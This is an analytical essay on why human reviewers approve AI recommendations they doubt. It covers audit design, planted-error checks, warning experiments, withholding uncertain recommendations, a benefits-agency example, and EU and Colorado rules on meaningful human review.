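
Researchers have tested few of these on reviewers who they knew had doubts, so much of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

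### Making disagreement less costly

Many review screens offer only "approve" and "reject". A third button, "approve, but I think this is probably wrong", would let an assessor object without holding up the case or ringing a manager. The employer could also count how often staff approve against their own judgment. If people defer mainly to avoid a confrontation, many should be willing to use the button.

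Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots report their own mistakes and near misses. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. Pilots use the system heavily, which suggests that professionals will disclose awkward information if it goes to someone outside their chain of command and is unlikely to hurt them. This heavy use doesn't show that they would report doubts about software, or that reporting them would improve decisions.

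Pressing the button doesn't stop the patient from losing their care. An assessor who would otherwise have rejected the refusal might just record a doubt and feel that they had done enough. When the harm is serious and hard to reverse, a recorded doubt should probably pause the decision until someone else has reviewed it.

Audits can discourage disagreement if they cover only overrides. Suppose an assessor approves 950 of 1,000 recommendations and overrides 50, and a manager examines all 50 overrides. The assessor can then avoid questions by approving. For the same effort, the manager could examine a random 5% of all decisions, or about 47 approvals and three overrides. The manager would no longer single out disagreement, and would find some of the bad recommendations the assessor approved. But the manager would also find few bad overrides, so an employer worried about those would need a larger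 sample. The research on accountability suggests using an auditor whose views the assessor doesn't know, and who asks how the assessor reached the decision.

An employer could promise not to punish an override that was reasonable when the assessor made it, which would reduce the extra penalty that assessors face when an override turns out to be wrong. The promise shouldn't cover every override, since most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse decisions when they departed from the algorithm. It could, for example, cover only overrides where the assessor wrote down, before anyone knew the outcome, a relevant fact that the software lacked or misread.

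Having to write a reason may make people object less, though, because it takes more work. The employer could keep the form very short, or ask for a line of explanation with approvals too. Staff also have to believe the promise, which they won't if a colleague who often overrides the AI never gets promoted. No experiment seems to have tested whether such a promise changes what reviewers approve when they have doubts.

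### Catching errors that nobody doubted

Airport screening software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether they spotted the fake. One reason is that people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planting errors among an AI's recommendations would likewise make errors less rare, so reviewers may look harder. They may also become more likely to flag correct recommendations as wrong.

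Planted errors are a poor test of whether assessors will act on their doubts. An assessor who suspects a test has good reason to reject the recommendation, even if they would have signed the same refusal for a real patient. And an assessor who approves a planted error may have missed it, or noticed it and kept quiet. The employer can't tell which unless it also collects assessors' private judgments.

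A second reviewer helps most if they don't know what the first one decided. In a small 2006 study, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match about five years earlier, and said the pair came from a notorious case of mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. Hiding the first reviewer's decision removes this kind of influence, but the second reviewer can still defer to the AI, so the employer may have to hide the AI's recommendation too. Both reviewers may also check less carefully if they know someone else is checking.

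Giving assessors more time is the simplest remedy and often the most expensive. If each assessor receives 60 refusals a day and can read only 40, the insurer needs 50% more assessors to get every file read. But once assessors have read a file, extra time may only help them talk themselves into the answer their manager wants.

### Warning reviewers about AI errors

Telling reviewers how often an AI is wrong takes almost no effort. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested this kind of warning in three experiments with 616 people. Participants pretended to be clinicians and diagnosed a made-up disease by judging whether pictures of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI advised them on 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all of the same type, with a 60 to 40 split. Participants then classified 25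 more pictures without the AI.

The table gives the share of mistakes people made on the type of picture the AI got wrong. (The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.)

| Experiment | What people read about the AI | With the AI | After it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
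| 1 | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | The general warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

The warning worked well in the second experiment. In the third, which repeated the second with an extra group, it made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. Warned people still made about eight times as many mistakes as people who never had the AI's help. So a warning is worth giving, but it isn't a reliable safeguard.

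Vicente and Matute also conclude that stressing an AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy. It did work better in their first experiment, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The information did no visible harm, since people were about equally accurate on the other pictures whatever they had read.

People followed the bad advice even though most knew the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% of those who had AI help and no warning said they had noticed errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 19%, close to the true 17%. Experienced reviewers may therefore learn little from a published error rate. They would probably learn more from knowing which kinds of case the AI gets wrong.

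The mistakes people made after the AI was off are a rough guide to what they had come to believe, since they no longer had advice to follow. By that measure, the AI had changed the way many of them read the pictures. But in the third experiment, mistakes fell from 32% to 15% once the AI was off among people who had read the warning, compared with 35% to 24% among those who hadn't. The warning may have made people doubt the AI more without making them contradict it much more often, in which case they would have approved more of its advice against their own judgment. This is only a possibility, because the two groups didn't differ significantly after the AI was off either, and nobody recorded what people privately thought about each picture.

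Publishing error rates could also protect reviewers from blame. Mock jurors in the brain-bleed experiment were much less likely to side against a radiologist who had disagreed with an AI if they knew that half of the AI's alarms were false.

### Withholding uncertain recommendations

McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing what the software recommends. If reviewers face an extra penalty for wrongly overriding one type of recommendation, the software should give that type less often. It should also give no recommendation when it is least certain, so that reviewers can act on what they know without getting into trouble for going against a recommendation.

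The earlier bail example, in which the judge and the algorithm each had a private number as a clue, gives an idea of how much this might help. The algorithm recommended detention when its number was above a half, and release otherwise. Under the assumptions used there, the judge detained about 2 of every 100 defendants against their own judgment. If the algorithm instead recommends detention only above two-thirds and release only below one-third, and otherwise gives no recommendation, that figure falls to about 1 in 100, and the expected loss from all mistakes falls by about a third.

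Most of that fall in losses comes from the information in the algorithm's silence, rather than from relieving the pressure on the judge. When the algorithm is silent, the judge can infer that its number is somewhere in the middle, and a judge who felt no such pressure would gain nearly as much. If the algorithm currently shows a detailed risk score, withholding it takes information away instead, and McLaughlin and Spiess argue only that the gain can outweigh this loss.

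The proposal is theoretical, and it depends on software that can accurately estimate its own uncertainty. Software that assigns high confidence to a wrong recommendation would still show it, even though withholding it would help the reviewer. Cases without a recommendation also take longer, so reviewers may resort to guessing if their employer adopts the proposal without giving them more time.

### A benefits reviewer with an override quota

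Suppose that each month a reviewer at a public benefits agency handles 400 AI recommendations to stop someone's disability payments, and that 40 of them are wrong. The agency allows the reviewer to override at most 5%, or 20. The reviewer has time to check only half of the files properly, including 20 of the wrong recommendations. Among the files they check, they doubt 80% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, which gives 16 sound doubts and nine mistaken ones. With 25 doubts and 20 overrides, the reviewer has to approve at least five recommendations they think are wrong.

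If the agency starts by giving the reviewer more time but keeps the quota, the reviewer will mostly have more doubts to suppress. Suppose the reviewer now checks 90% of the files and has about 45 doubts, of which 29 are sound. The quota still allows only 20 overrides, so the reviewer must approve at least 56% of the files they doubt, up from 20%.

The agency should therefore remove the override quota first, so that the reviewer no longer has to ration overrides. Some overrides will be mistakes, and the agency will keep paying about 16 people a month who should no longer qualify. If wrongly stopping a payment does three times as much harm as wrongly continuing one, preventing 29 wrongful stops easily outweighs these mistakes. It might not if the reviewer's doubts were much less accurate.

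The agency should track overrides to spot problems but set no target in either direction. Replacing the maximum with a minimum would make reviewers look more independent but lead to worse decisions. Suppose the agency expects at least 20 overrides a month, and in a quiet month a reviewer has only 12 real doubts. The reviewer then has to invent eight more, and will probably choose cases where nobody will complain, such as letting payments continue to people who clearly no longer qualify.

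Even without a quota, reviewers may worry about how their manager will react to overrides. Auditing the same share of approvals and overrides makes approving a less safe choice, and reviewers risk less by overriding if they are protected when a well-explained override turns out to be wrong. Reviewers could respond by copying the same explanation into every file, so auditors would need to compare explanations with the evidence. Managers may also keep an informal count of each reviewer's overrides. To prevent this, the agency could show managers only team totals and send individual decisions to the auditors.

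Next, the agency adds a button for recording doubt, which gives another option to a reviewer who isn't confident enough to override or doesn't dare to. Payments continue while a second reviewer looks at the file. If the second reviewer received only doubted files, they would know the first one had doubts, so the agency mixes the 45 doubted files with 45 others and removes the first decision from all of them. At 20 minutes a file, this takes 30 hours a month. The first reviewer might start sending every difficult case to the second, in which case the agency would see recorded doubts rise and overrides fall.

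Finally, each month the agency adds files for eight invented claimants, each containing a known error. A reviewer who checks 90% of files and recognises 80% of the errors in them should object to about six of the eight. An equally good reviewer could easily catch only four in a month by chance, so the agency should judge teams over a year rather than individuals over a month. If it punished reviewers for each miss, they would learn to look for test files.

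To test these changes, the agency could introduce them in a random half of its teams. It would learn more from how many recommendations reviewers approve despite doubting them, and how many wrong decisions a blind check later finds, than from the number of overrides.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act would cover this agency, because it treats software that helps public authorities decide who gets essential benefits as high-risk. Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that build such systems. These companies must design each system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

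When a system identifies someone from a distance, for example by their face, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. "Separately" doesn't clearly mean that the second person must not know the first one's answer.

Under the original Act, these duties were to apply to uses such as benefits decisions from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would let them start as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Whether the duties already bind an organisation therefore depends on whether those amendments are in force.

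The two articles mostly concern reviewers' competence, attention and formal power. The requirement for "authority" comes closest to addressing suppressed doubt, and a regulator could reasonably argue that a reviewer with a strict override quota lacks it. But neither article protects reviewers who are penalized for using their authority. A reviewer could be well trained, understand automation bias and have a working "reject" button, and still approve a recommendation they doubt because the last person who rejected one lost a bonus.

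Colorado's rules define in more detail what counts as a real review. The state's attorney general adopted them in November 2026 for a law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains how they apply to hiring. If an AI scores or ranks a candidate and the employer looks at the result before or while deciding, the rules presume that the AI materially influenced the decision. The law then covers the tool, and the employer must tell rejected candidates what part it played. Candidates can also ask for a person to review the decision, and AI may not assist in that review.

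An employer that wants to claim the AI had no material influence on a decision must rebut the presumption with evidence that a person really made it. That person must have independently analysed substantial information other than the AI's output, with enough time, expertise and authority to do so. A manager who interviews candidates and reads their work could probably meet this standard even after seeing the scores, provided the employer has evidence of the review, but a manager who simply hires the top name on the list could not.

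As of early December 2026, the rules were adopted but not yet final, according to Staney. A court order has also paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case, and employers will have 60 days to fix a violation.

Real review is expensive. AFSA (2026), a trade group for lenders, told the state that real review requires qualified reviewers, training, access to the original evidence and a way to track what reviewers do. It asked the state not to enforce the rules for nine to twelve months. The list is realistic, even though lenders have an interest in making the rules sound burdensome. The benefits agency would need much the same things.

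Colorado's standard could still miss suppressed doubt. Suppose a recruiter spends an hour on the applications, decides that the candidate the AI ranked first is wrong for the job, and hires that candidate anyway because the boss trusts the ranking. The employer could point to an independent review by an expert with enough time and formal authority, even though the ranking decided the result. A record of the recruiter's doubt would expose this, so an employer that wants to rebut the presumption has a reason not to keep one.

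An employer may also offer as evidence a decision that didn't match the AI's output. That is sensible, because a firm that has never departed from the AI's rankings probably isn't reviewing them. But it also gives employers a reason to make a few harmless overrides for show. Even sincere overrides don't show whether people believed in the recommendations they approved.

### Can better design rescue human oversight?

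Ben Green argues that laws like these can do harm even when organisations follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Requiring human oversight then gives false reassurance. A government can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that a human will catch its errors, and blame that human when they don't.

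Suppressed doubt strengthens this argument. When a reviewer signs a decision they think is wrong, the agency can truthfully tell the claimant that a qualified person looked at the case. The claimant will naturally assume that this person agreed.

Green would require agencies to show in advance that using an algorithm is appropriate and that people can oversee it as proposed, and then to open that evidence to public scrutiny. This puts the burden on the organisation that benefits from the software instead of on the reviewer. But a failed test doesn't show what to do next, because people deciding without the algorithm make mistakes too, and the child-protection teams that Grimon and Mills studied did better with a risk score than without one.

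*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that people can get worse at overseeing AI agents over time. Agents carry out many steps on their own and produce more material than anyone can read. The person using an agent also has to supervise it, approving one request after another until they stop paying attention. Meanwhile, they get less practice at the work itself, so they become less able to recognise mistakes. The paper describes experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. It adds that developers may use people's careless approvals to train the next system, creating a feedback loop.

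This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from tasks such as writing essays with AI, which is quite far from supervising an agent. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt its coding agent more often than new ones also suggests that practice can improve some kinds of supervision. But if the paper's argument is correct, an organisation could mistake a loss of skill for progress. Reviewers who have lost the skill to spot errors have fewer doubts to suppress, so they would approve fewer outputs against their own judgment and complain less about pressure, while more wrong outputs got through.

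Mitchell and colleagues recommend keeping oversight and adding deliberate pauses at important steps, displays that help people catch up with what an agent has done, staff rotations before people tire, and regular practice without the AI. These measures would help with attention and skill, but they would do little for someone who knows the agent is wrong and doesn't want to say so.

Gaube and colleagues are more optimistic, although they accept that oversight often fails and may sometimes be impossible. They argue that oversight should be shared among several people rather than depend on one person watching one output. Someone has to correct individual decisions as they happen, others should look for patterns across many cases and change the system, and compliance staff should enforce the rules. A senior radiologist, for example, might audit colleagues' decisions while a safety officer checks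 whether the AI is becoming less accurate.

Dividing the work like this could help with suppressed doubt, because a frightened reviewer wouldn't have to win an argument alone. If 30 assessors separately record doubts about the same kind of refusal, a safety officer can raise the pattern with the software's developer without naming any of them. This works only if the officer has the power to change or suspend the software and doesn't report to the manager who set the targets. Gaube and colleagues propose their framework without testing whether it works, so an agency that followed it would still have to produce the evidence that Green asks for.
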